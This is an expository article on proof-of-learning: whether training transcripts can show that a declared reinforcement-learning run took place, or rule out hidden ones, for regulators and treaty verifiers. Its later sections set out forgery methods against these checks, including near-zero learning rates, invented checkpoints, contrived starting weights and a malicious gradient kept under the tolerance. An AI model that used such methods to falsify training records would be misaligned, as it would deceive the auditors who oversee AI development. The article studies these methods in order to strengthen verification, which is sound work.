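# Proof-of-learning for reinforcement learning: what training transcripts can certify and what they can rule out

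## What is being proved, and how reinforcement learning differs

Proof-of-learning lets the developer of a machine learning model show how it trained the model. During training, the developer keeps a record that includes saved copies of the unfinished model. It gives this record to an outside party, who repeats a few of the recorded steps and compares the results. Researchers designed the method for training on a dataset that exists before training starts. Many of the strongest language models now also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own training examples while it learns. That changes what the record has to contain and may change what checking it can establish.

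Proof-of-learning was originally meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, wanted the victim of a model theft to be able to show that it, and not the thief, had done the computation to train the model. Regulators worry instead that a developer could lie about its training data. A model can hide abilities from anyone who only puts questions to it, and an auditor who knows the training data knows better where to look. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed training records as a remedy, for use with rival states as well as companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explains that a government may refuse to limit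 its own AI development if it cannot tell whether other governments are limiting theirs.

### Gradient steps, checkpoints and commitments

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a list of numbers that runs to billions in a large language model. Training changes the weights in small moves called gradient steps. At each step the training program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on them. It then works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves it a little in that direction:

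$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t; B_t)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales the size of the step. For example, if a network has a single weight of 2 and a loss of $(w-5)^2$, the slope is −6, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.6, closer to the minimum at 5. Training programs usually also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer's state, and the next step depends on these too.

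A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, along with the optimizer's state if a later calculation needs it. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints, if only to recover from crashes. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the next batches and the settings can rerun the steps that follow and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two will be close but often not identical, because different chips round numbers differently. Jia and colleagues note that two runs with the same starting weights and the same order of batches can end with very different weights on different hardware, so a check has to rerun short stretches of training.

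The literature borrows the roles of prover and verifier from cryptography. The prover trained the model and wants others to believe its account of the training. The verifier, which could be a regulator, an inspector or a treaty body, checks that account. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier has access to the data and the weights and will keep them secret. They also assume that the prover may well be dishonest, but will lie only if it expects to go undetected.

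Commitments stop a prover from rewriting the record after learning which part the verifier wants to see. They rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). For a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. A prover who publishes a file's hash can therefore keep the file private but can no longer swap it for another. If outsiders could guess the contents, they could hash their guess and compare, so a careful prover adds some random characters before hashing. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used hashes to check downloads while training a language model of 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with outside contributors' computers generating the text. Each computer hashed the weights it had downloaded and compared the result with the hash from the training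 machines. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one originally hashed, so a prover can still commit to a false record.

The usual tool for large records is a Merkle tree, which commits to many items with one string and lets the prover open them one at a time. Suppose the prover has four batches of data, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It hashes each batch, then hashes the first two results together to get a string $x$, and the last two to get $y$. Finally, it hashes $x$ and $y$ together and publishes the result, called the root. If the verifier later asks for $c$, the prover sends $c$, the hash of $d$, and $x$. The verifier uses these to compute $y$ and then the root, and checks that the root matches the published one. The other three batches stay private. With a million batches, opening one takes about 20 hashes.

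### One step of reinforcement learning

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. Each token counts as one action (*DéjàQ*, 2026). A rollout is one complete sampled answer, including any results the policy gets from running code or querying a search engine along the way.

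A step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy samples several rollouts, which differ because the program draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. A reward function then gives each rollout a score. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models, the scoring of mathematics and code followed fixed rules: a mathematical answer had to match the known solution, a program had to pass a set of tests, and the output had to follow a prescribed format. Such rules can reward bad work. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out that a test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a wrong program may pass. For a proof about training this hardly matters, since the proof concerns which reward the developer used and not whether it was a good one. (Papers on reinforcement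 learning often call the scoring program a "verifier" as well. Here the word always means the party that checks the prover.)

There are several ways to turn rewards into a change of weights. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt instead. If the prompt has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

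$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and four rollouts end in 102, 92, 112 and 102. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. To redo this step, a verifier has to know which variant of the calculation the prover used. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes a standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±0.87. *AgentMath* (2025), which used GRPO to train a model that calls tools while it solves mathematical problems, adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

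The weights then move so as to raise the following objective, given here without the extra penalty that some versions subtract, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026):

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \cdots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

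Here $\theta$ stands for the weights that the step is changing (the $W$ of the previous formula), $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with those weights, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the rollouts. The prompt is $q$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and rollouts. The $i$-th rollout, $o_i$, is $n_i$ tokens long and contributes $J_i$ to the objective. Its token at position $t$ is $o_{i,t}$, and the tokens before that are $o_{i,<t}$ (in this formula $t$ counts tokens, not training steps). The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where the developer chooses $\varepsilon$.

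In the example, the two policies are the same before the first update, so every ratio is 1. The objective then averages to zero, but its gradient generally does not. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the two wrong ones. Clipping matters later, if the program makes further updates from the same rollouts. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2, and suppose that a token in the first rollout has gone from a probability of 0.50 to 0.65. Its ratio is 1.3 and the clipped value is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which doesn't change with the weights, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. The same is true of a token in a wrong rollout that has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35. But if a token in a wrong rollout has become more probable, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

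Rollouts are on-policy if the current version of the policy wrote them, and off-policy if they come from an older version or another source. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. For *DeepSeekMath*, the program sampled 64 answers per question and made one update before sampling again, so every update used on-policy rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each update of the model R1-Zero used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions, but the program generated 8,192 at a time and split them into 16 portions. Only the first portion was strictly on-policy. The weights had changed 15 times by the time the program used the last one. *RollVerify* (2026) covers a case in which long answers left unfinished when a training phase begins are continued afterwards under the new weights, so two versions of the policy may have written different parts of one rollout.

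### Where the training data come from

In training on fixed data, batch $t$ is an entry in a list. The prover can write down the whole list, commit to it and only then start the run, and batch 5,000 will be the same whatever the weights are when training gets there. In reinforcement learning the list does not exist yet. If $q_t$ stands for the prompts at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the random numbers that the sampling uses, an on-policy step looks like this:

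$$B_t = \text{rollouts}(W_t,\ q_t,\ s_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = \text{update}(W_t,\ B_t)$$

In reinforcement learning, the current weights determine the rollouts, which in turn determine the next weights. A small change at step 100 can therefore alter the rollouts at step 101 and all the training that follows. The prover can commit in advance to the prompts, the reward program, the settings and the source of randomness, but not to the rollouts the model trains on.

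A developer could avoid the difficulty by sampling all the rollouts before training begins, but the trained model may perform worse. *DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of rejection sampling fine-tuning on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. This method samples answers, keeps the correct ones, and trains on them as ordinary examples. One version sampled all the answers from the starting model, and the other sampled them from the current model as training progressed. They performed about equally well at first, but the second later pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. The researchers attributed this to the growing difference between the model in training and the starting model. Developers therefore have a good reason to let the data depend on the weights.

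The same paper also shows that the two kinds of training update the model in much the same way. Ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO both adjust the probabilities of tokens in a given text, but they differ in where the text comes from and in the coefficient on each adjustment. For ordinary fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1. For the four answers to 17 × 6, GRPO starts with coefficients of +1, −1, −1 and +1, while rejection sampling fine-tuning would keep the two correct answers at +1 and drop the others. Whether rejection sampling fine-tuning counts as reinforcement learning is partly a matter of definition, and anyone writing a rule about reinforcement learning would have to decide.

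### Two questions

Such a rule is plausible, because several proposals would restrict general agents while letting developers continue to build narrow tools. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024) addresses systems that nobody can test safely. Its core proposal is to forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, a class that includes agents trained by reinforcement learning, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* would permit "Tool AI" and prohibit systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would limit computation but allow the treaty's agency to make exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical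 technology.

None of these regimes draws its line at the use of reinforcement learning. Keep The Future Human counts AlphaGo, a Go-playing program trained partly by reinforcement learning, among the least problematic systems. But developers commonly use reinforcement learning to turn a language model into an agent, so an inspector under any of these regimes would want to know whether a developer had used it, and for what.

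That leads to two questions. The first is whether a training record can convince a sceptical verifier that a declared reinforcement learning run took place as described, with the stated prompts, reward, settings and final model. The second is whether a training record can show that a developer did no reinforcement learning on a particular model, or anywhere in its data centres, when the developer claims this. These questions follow a division that Baker and colleagues make for AI agreements in general, between verifying that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared ones.

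## Training transcripts when the data are fixed

Most of the research so far is about whether a developer can prove that it carried out a declared training run, and most of it assumes a fixed dataset. The prover gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. The verifier then replays a sample of the recorded steps. The protocols differ mainly in the kind of dishonest prover they are designed to catch, which largely determines what else they require.

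### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) introduced the original protocol. During training, the prover saves the weights every $k$ steps. For every step, the prover logs which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp, so a thief cannot copy the log and claim to have published it first. If the data are private, the prover can withhold them until the verifier asks, because the hashes in the log prevent the prover from swapping the data later.

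Verification begins with the initial weights. Training from scratch starts from random numbers with a known distribution, and a statistical test can tell whether the reported weights fit it. In experiments with two image classifiers, the test rejected the larger network's weights after a single update and the smaller network's after about seven. If the run started from an existing model, the prover also has to supply a proof for that model, and so on back to a random start. Reinforcement learning of a language model normally starts from a trained model, so a proof of it would need such a chain.

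The verifier then replays the $k$ steps after a checkpoint $W_t$ and arrives at the weights $W'_{t+k}$. The reproduction error is their distance from the recorded checkpoint:

$$\varepsilon(t) = d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k})$$

Even most honest provers have an error above zero, because rounding can make the result of an addition depend on its order. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders, and the small differences build up from step to step.

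The verifier therefore needs a tolerance larger than any error that honest replay produces and smaller than the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Jia and colleagues measured both for a small image classifier, ResNet-20, trained for 200 passes over the data with 390 steps in each. The largest error was 0.001 of the distance between independent models when they replayed one step at a time, and 0.955 when they replayed the whole run at once. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Replaying from one checkpoint per pass kept the error well below 1 without deterministic operations.

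To save computation, the verifier replays only the segments in which the weights changed most, a fixed number from each pass. Honest training tends to change the weights in small steps, while splicing unrelated checkpoints together leaves large gaps. The researchers expected errors from other shortcuts to be easiest to see in large changes too. If the prover saves a checkpoint every 39 steps, each pass has ten segments, and replaying the one with the largest change takes a tenth of the original computation. Saving only one checkpoint per pass takes less storage, but the verifier must then repeat the entire run. Because the selection rule is predictable, a forger can also try to keep the weight changes in false segments small.

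Jia and colleagues had ownership disputes in mind, so they assume a forger who has stolen the final weights and knows the architecture, the dataset and the settings, but not the random choices made during training. They count a forgery as a success only if it takes less computation than the original training. A forger who works backwards from the final weights has to find, for each step, the weights from which that step could have started. Checking one candidate takes a gradient computation, so they argue that inventing the history takes at least as much computation as training. A thief with that much computing power might as well train a model. A regulator can't rely on this argument, because a company that wants to hide how it trained a model may be willing to spend as much on a false history as it spent on the training.

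### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues dropped the limit on the forger's computing. Their version of the problem, proof-of-training-data, covers every computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more computing than the training run. Let $D^*$ be the dataset that the prover used and $W^*$ the final weights. With high probability, the verifier should accept the true transcript and reject any feasible forgery that pairs $W^*$ with a dataset other than $D^*$.

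A transcript can show how a model was trained only if two conditions hold. Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that could not have come from training on the stated data. Uniqueness means that the prover cannot find a second dataset, with suitable settings, that would honestly lead to the same final weights $W^*$. Without uniqueness, a prover could declare $W^*$ to be its initial weights and report a trivial run that hardly changes them. Every replay would succeed, but the verifier would learn nothing about where $W^*$ came from. Such a transcript is forged, meaning that it passes the checks but does not describe the training that produced the model.

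For replay, Choi and colleagues divide the reproduction error by the distance that the weights travelled during the segment:

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of segment $i$, and $\hat W_i$ is the weights the verifier gets by replaying the segment. The error is 0.05 if the recorded and replayed weights both move 10 units and end 0.5 apart, and 1.41 if they move 10 units at right angles to each other.

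**Fixing the start and the order.** To get uniqueness, the protocol takes away the prover's freedom to choose the initial weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed $s$, which the prover has to compute from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the examples, and $\circ$ joins strings end to end. The prover chooses the 32-bit number $s_{\text{rand}}$, so that a developer can repeat an experiment with different seeds. Public random number generators turn $s$ into the initial weights and the data order. The last examples in that order form a validation set, which the prover must not train on.

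Suppose a prover wants to pass off a false dataset by crafting a batch whose gradient pushes the weights towards $W^*$. To do that, it has to know what the weights will be when training reaches the batch. These depend on the initial weights and the order of the data, which in turn depend on the hash of every example, including the ones it is crafting. Changing a single bit of one example changes both the initial weights and the order, so as far as anyone knows, the prover can only guess and check.

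Choi and colleagues argue informally, but do not prove, that it is hopeless to guess a random start that will lead to a given set of weights. Reordering the units in a hidden layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such orderings, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. If the resulting weights lie far apart, a random start will almost never end near a given target, but they may not lie far apart. Simple linear models, for example, end up near the same weights wherever they start. The scheme also requires the full dataset to exist before training begins, which is why Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning.

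**A cheap test for memorization.** Replay is too expensive to use on every segment, so a forger might invent most of the checkpoints and hope that the verifier looks elsewhere. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test, which uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text that it has just trained on than on similar text that is new to it. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, they define memorization as

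$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $D_v$ is the validation set. The rise in memorization over segment $i$ is

$$\Delta(d, i) = M(d, W_i) - M(d, W_{i-1})$$

Suppose that before a segment the average validation loss is 3.30 and the loss on $d$ is 3.28, and that afterwards they are 3.25 and 3.10. Memorization of $d$, the gap between the two, has risen from 0.02 to 0.15. One example is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many from the data reported for the segment and counts how many show a larger rise than the median training example. If the segment had not trained on these examples, about half of them would. The probability of at least 65 out of 100 doing so by chance is about 0.2%.

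A related calculation estimates how much of the stated data the prover skipped. The verifier finds the cut-off below which the lowest tenth of the validation examples' rises fall. Examples the prover trained on seldom fall below it, but a tenth of skipped examples do, because they behave like validation examples. If 5% of the segment's examples fall below the cut-off, the prover skipped at most about half of the segment.

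For the main experiment, the team trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorization of each segment's data was highest at the next checkpoint and then slowly faded. This pattern was clearer in larger models from the Pythia family, tested up to a billion parameters. The effect weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate gets small.

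They also simulated four kinds of cheating:

- The prover joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data.
- It hides the jump by inserting averages of the two checkpoints. The validation loss can then look perfectly smooth, but the inserted checkpoints fail the memorization test.
- It skips part of the stated data. The estimate of the skipped share told honest segments apart from those in which the prover had skipped as little as 5%.
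- It trains on extra data that it does not report. The memorization test finds nothing, because the verifier does not know which text to test.

Undisclosed extra training is the most relevant of these to ruling out hidden reinforcement learning. The researchers added either 50% more web text or 5% of program code to one segment. The weights then moved suspiciously far, and replaying the segment exposed the addition. If a prover adds data throughout the run, a few random replays should reveal it. But the authors acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The defences would also miss small direct edits to the weights, and a prover might mask a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

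The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size, and computing a loss takes roughly a third as much work as training on the same data (4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%). The full protocol also replays every segment that looks suspicious and some random ones, and with 18 segments each replay adds 5.6%. The 1.3% figure therefore covers only the memorization and seed checks, which can't detect undisclosed data by themselves.

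### Comparing gradients instead of weights

When the verifier replays a segment, it has to decide whether a small mismatch is rounding or fraud. A distance between weights reduces millions or billions of differences to one number, so a careful cheat could go undetected. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients instead.

In their setting, a customer pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. Before training, the customer publishes the settings, the seeds, the order of the data, and hashes of the starting model and the dataset. The provider trains the model, keeps a checkpoint every $s$ steps (the stride), and posts a commitment to all the checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. After the commitment is posted, a random draw decides which segments a committee will replay. *SciCheck* (2026), a protocol from November for checking scientific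 training runs, draws its segments in a similar way and commits to the checkpoints after each pass over the data. The trainer keeps the drawn segments and deletes the others, so it stores at most one pass of checkpoints plus the segments drawn earlier.

For each segment in the draw, the *OVIG* committee ends up with two sets of weights: its own and the provider's. It computes a gradient at both, using the same batch. If the two sets differ by a small amount $\delta$, the gradients differ by

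$$g(W+\delta) - g(W) = \bar H \delta$$

where $\bar H$ is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss between the two points. Imagine that the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A shift of 0.001 in either direction gives the same distance between weights. The gradients, however, differ by 0.1 in the steep direction and by only 0.00001 in the flat one. Comparing gradients thus gives more weight to changes that affect the declared training objective. The same formula suggests a weakness, since a change that makes little difference on the declared data leaves little trace, even if it matters for other inputs.

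Su and colleagues set the tolerance by experiment. They run honest training on several types of GPU and record the largest difference in each coordinate of the gradient. From these differences they build a profile of percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, and multiply it by three for safety. The committee accepts a segment only if its differences stay under the profile at every percentile. This catches fraud that affects only a few coordinates, which an average could hide. In tests on language and image models, they calibrated the profile on 100 steps and applied it to the next 3,000 honest ones. Even without the safety factor, it wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of them. With the factor, but on a different dataset, the worst rate was 1.1%.

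They then tried five attacks, four of which were shortcuts or tampering: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with less precision than declared, and slightly altering the inputs. They tampered with 200 of the 1,000 segments in each run, and the check caught all 200 and rejected no honest segments. They tried strides from 1 to 4,000 steps.

In the fifth attack, the provider knows the boundary and adds as much of a malicious gradient as will fit under it. The aim was to make the model prefer a chosen wrong answer in 100 cases where it had been nearly undecided. With no check, this worked in 86 cases on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It never worked under the gradient boundary. A limit on the distance between weights also stopped the attack when the committee compared every step, but all 100 attempts succeeded when it compared only every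 2,000th step. Under the memorization test, 86 attempts succeeded, as many as with no check, but the researchers ran this test without any replay, so the result does not describe the whole protocol of Choi and colleagues.

The reported overhead is 14.3%, estimated for a million-step run that fine-tunes one 24.9-million-parameter layer of Qwen3-4B while a committee of five audits 5% of the segments. A stride of 2,000 steps divides the run into 500 segments, of which the committee audits 25. Storage falls from about 90 tebibytes at a stride of 1 to 46 gibibytes at this stride. A provider who cheats in a single segment has a 95% chance of going undetected, so the protocol also requires a deposit, about $490 in this example, which the provider forfeits if caught.

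A deposit may deter a contractor who cares about money, but it is unlikely to stop a government that is hiding a weapons programme. *OVIG* also depends on the customer choosing the starting model and the data independently of the provider. When a regulator checks an AI company, the company has usually chosen both itself, so the regulator again has to worry about a false history that replays correctly.

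### Keeping the model and the data secret

All these checks require the verifier to see weights and training data, which companies and states guard closely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests replaying segments in a data centre that both sides trust. Both sides would still have to agree on the building and its machines. The paper also proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory. The prover would then have to show that its transcript is the only feasible one leading to those snapshots.

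A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that it carried out a training step correctly while keeping the weights secret. Baker and colleagues estimate that existing techniques add an overhead of about 500,000 times the cost of training. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design that they expect to add only 2 to 10% to the developer's costs.

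Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to the dataset, the initial weights and a machine-readable description of the training step. The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description. During the run, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and publish the hashes in a chain.

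A developer could still invent mutually consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. The design therefore includes network taps, devices that the auditor installs on the cables between the machines. Large models need many machines, which exchange data at every step. The taps hash this traffic, and the developer's account has to match. The taps also show how many steps there were, so a developer that ran more steps than it declared would have to explain the extra traffic. A weaker variant uses the cluster's existing network cards, which sign their own measurements.

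Later the auditor issues challenges, each naming a step, one of its intermediate results and some random entries in that result. The developer loads the weights for that step, which it has to keep or be able to recreate, and reruns the step. It feeds the values into a program that confirms they match the earlier hashes, recalculates the chosen entries and produces the zero-knowledge proof.

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and the design reduces the computation needed to check a product by recalculating only a sample of its entries. A well-known shortcut, multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results, works for exact numbers. With the rounded numbers that GPUs use, the two sides round differently and the test rejects correct results. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses them all with a probability of about $10^{-20}$. If 0.1%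 are wrong, the probability is about 1%, and a change to a handful of entries will usually escape this part of the check.

Random challenges can also expose extra data. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it committed to, half of its steps use examples outside the committed dataset. Seven random checks of the inputs would then have a 99% chance of finding at least one such step.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated what verification would cost for a $100 million training run the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours and cost about $14,000. They suggest a mixture of about 10,600 challenges, nearly all of them small, for $326,000 in total. Replay must match the original bit for bit, and the software settings that guarantee this slow down training, which costs more than the challenges do.

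The team measured only this slowdown out of the 2 to 10% overhead, and the figure for hashing is an estimate. On a model with 7 billion parameters and eight GPUs, the slowdown was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192. The measurements also leave out a common way of splitting each layer across the chips in one machine. Existing settings that make this splitting deterministic reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%, and the team proposes to write new software for it. The taps don't capture traffic inside a machine.

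A more basic uncertainty is whether the proof can cover the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradient. The authors write that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this pass for a full language model with the arithmetic GPUs use in practice. They call producing one their riskiest milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They list it among thirteen open problems and estimate that a working prototype will take 36 months. Their design covers only pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Reinforcement learning is one of the extensions they have yet to work out.

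Research since June has not closed this gap. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), from October, certifies the outcome of training a language model, with proofs that take 41 to 59 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. But its benchmarks use synthetic whole-number inputs, not real training data or ordinary GPU arithmetic. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), from November, lists a representative system for auditing training steps that handles up to 11.2 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a request for funding, lists limits on pre-training compute as the first goal and leaves the prototypes to a separate team.

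Others rely less on zero-knowledge proofs. In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), the training system signs a record of each update with a key that the verifier can trace to a published program. Each record commits to the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the update, and the verifier checks that every update starts where the previous one ended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, also favours network taps for collecting evidence. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes replay in an isolated facility the tentative plan A, with zero-knowledge proofs as plan B if they mature. That ranking seems right for now, since replay already works on real training runs.

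### Assumptions compared

| Protocol | Data | Hardware | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | A fixed dataset, either public or private with published hashes | The verifier can replay segments, possibly on different chips | A thief who has the weights and the data but not the random choices, and who wants to spend less than training cost |
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | The whole dataset exists before training, and the verifier may see it | The verifier can replay segments approximately | The developer itself, with any feasible amount of computing, if it expects to escape detection |
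| *OVIG* (Su and colleagues) | The customer fixes the starting model, the data and their order, and the committee may see them | The committee can replay segments on GPUs for which the boundary holds | A provider that wants to make money and can lose a deposit; most of the committee is honest |
| Zero-knowledge design (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | The developer commits to the dataset in advance and keeps it private | Training is repeatable bit for bit, with taps or trusted network cards between machines | A developer that may invent records but cannot corrupt the auditor's devices or break the cryptography |

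## Forged transcripts, and why reinforcement learning removes the main defence

In 2021, the year Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, another team forged transcripts that passed its checks. Researchers have since published forgeries that rely on convenient starting weights, altered or reordered data, invented checkpoints, or the verifier's tolerance for rounding errors. Most of these have a known defence when the model is trained on a fixed dataset. The most important one requires the prover to commit to all its data before it can know the weights, which is impossible when the model generates its own training data.

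### Starting weights and loose tolerances

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, considered a thief who has the final weights and can use and alter the training data. The thief needs a training history that leads from random starting weights to the stolen ones. The test of the starting weights checks only their overall distribution, not the position of each value in the network, so the thief can draw genuine random values and arrange them to start unusually close to the stolen model.

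The forger then exploits the tolerance by inventing checkpoints, each within the tolerance of the one before, that gradually approach the stolen weights. The forger also alters the training images imperceptibly until they produce almost no gradient. The verifier's replay then hardly moves the weights, so the result is close enough to the next recorded checkpoint to pass.

The main experiment trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 image collection. An honest run took 78,000 steps, with one gradient computation each. Each forged step took 31 such computations, so a forgery with fewer than about 2,500 steps takes less computation than honest training. Measured by running time, the limit was about 4,000 steps. A little over 1,000 steps were enough for a forgery to pass under all four distance measures tested. The forgery also worked with images that the original run had not used.

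*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that this attack works only against a lax verifier. Zhang's team had assumed that the verifier compares checkpoints only every 100 steps and, on CIFAR-100, accepts differences of up to a tenth of the distance between independently trained models. The forgery failed when Fang and colleagues made both numbers ten times smaller.

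A simpler forgery gets past any fixed tolerance. The forged record states a learning rate close to zero, so replaying the steps barely changes the weights, whatever the data are. This forgery passed even when the verifier replayed every step. Each forged checkpoint takes no more computation than one forward pass through the network. If the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, honest training takes about 300 times as much computation.

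The remedy is to scale the tolerance to how far the weights move. Fang and colleagues suggest rejecting a step if the difference between the recorded and replayed updates is larger than the smaller update. This stopped every attack known at the time. The normalized error of Choi and colleagues has a similar effect. If the recorded weights move by 1 unit and the replayed weights do not move, the difference is 1 and the average movement is 0.5, so the error is 2, the highest value the formula allows. Honest replay gives an error near zero.

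Fang and colleagues also attacked Jia's rule of replaying only the largest weight changes in each pass over the data. The forger included five large but genuine updates per pass and invented the rest, so a verifier that replayed the five largest changes never checked an invented one. A verifier can avoid this by choosing segments at random after the prover has committed to the record.

### False data

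All these forgeries contain steps that never happened. A forger could instead take real gradient steps that end at the chosen weights, using data made for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a final batch whose gradient would cover all the remaining distance to those weights. After about as much computing time as honest training takes, the reproduction error was still 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest record.

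Fang and colleagues explain the failure by counting dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values and the network has about 270,000 weights, so one image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. The argument is weaker for a batch of 128 images, which contains about 393,000 values, more than the number of weights. However, each value must be a whole number from 0 to 255, which still limits the updates a batch can produce.

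They also tested whether a forger could reach the stolen weights by reordering the original images. They tried every training image in turn, first from fresh random weights and then after 200 passes of training, and none moved the network closer to the target. Regrouping the images into different batches is unlikely to help either, since a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. When they optimized artificial images, the network tended to fit the images less well as it moved closer to the target. These experiments give some evidence that steering is hard even for a forger who knows the current weights, but they cover only two image classifiers and a few methods.

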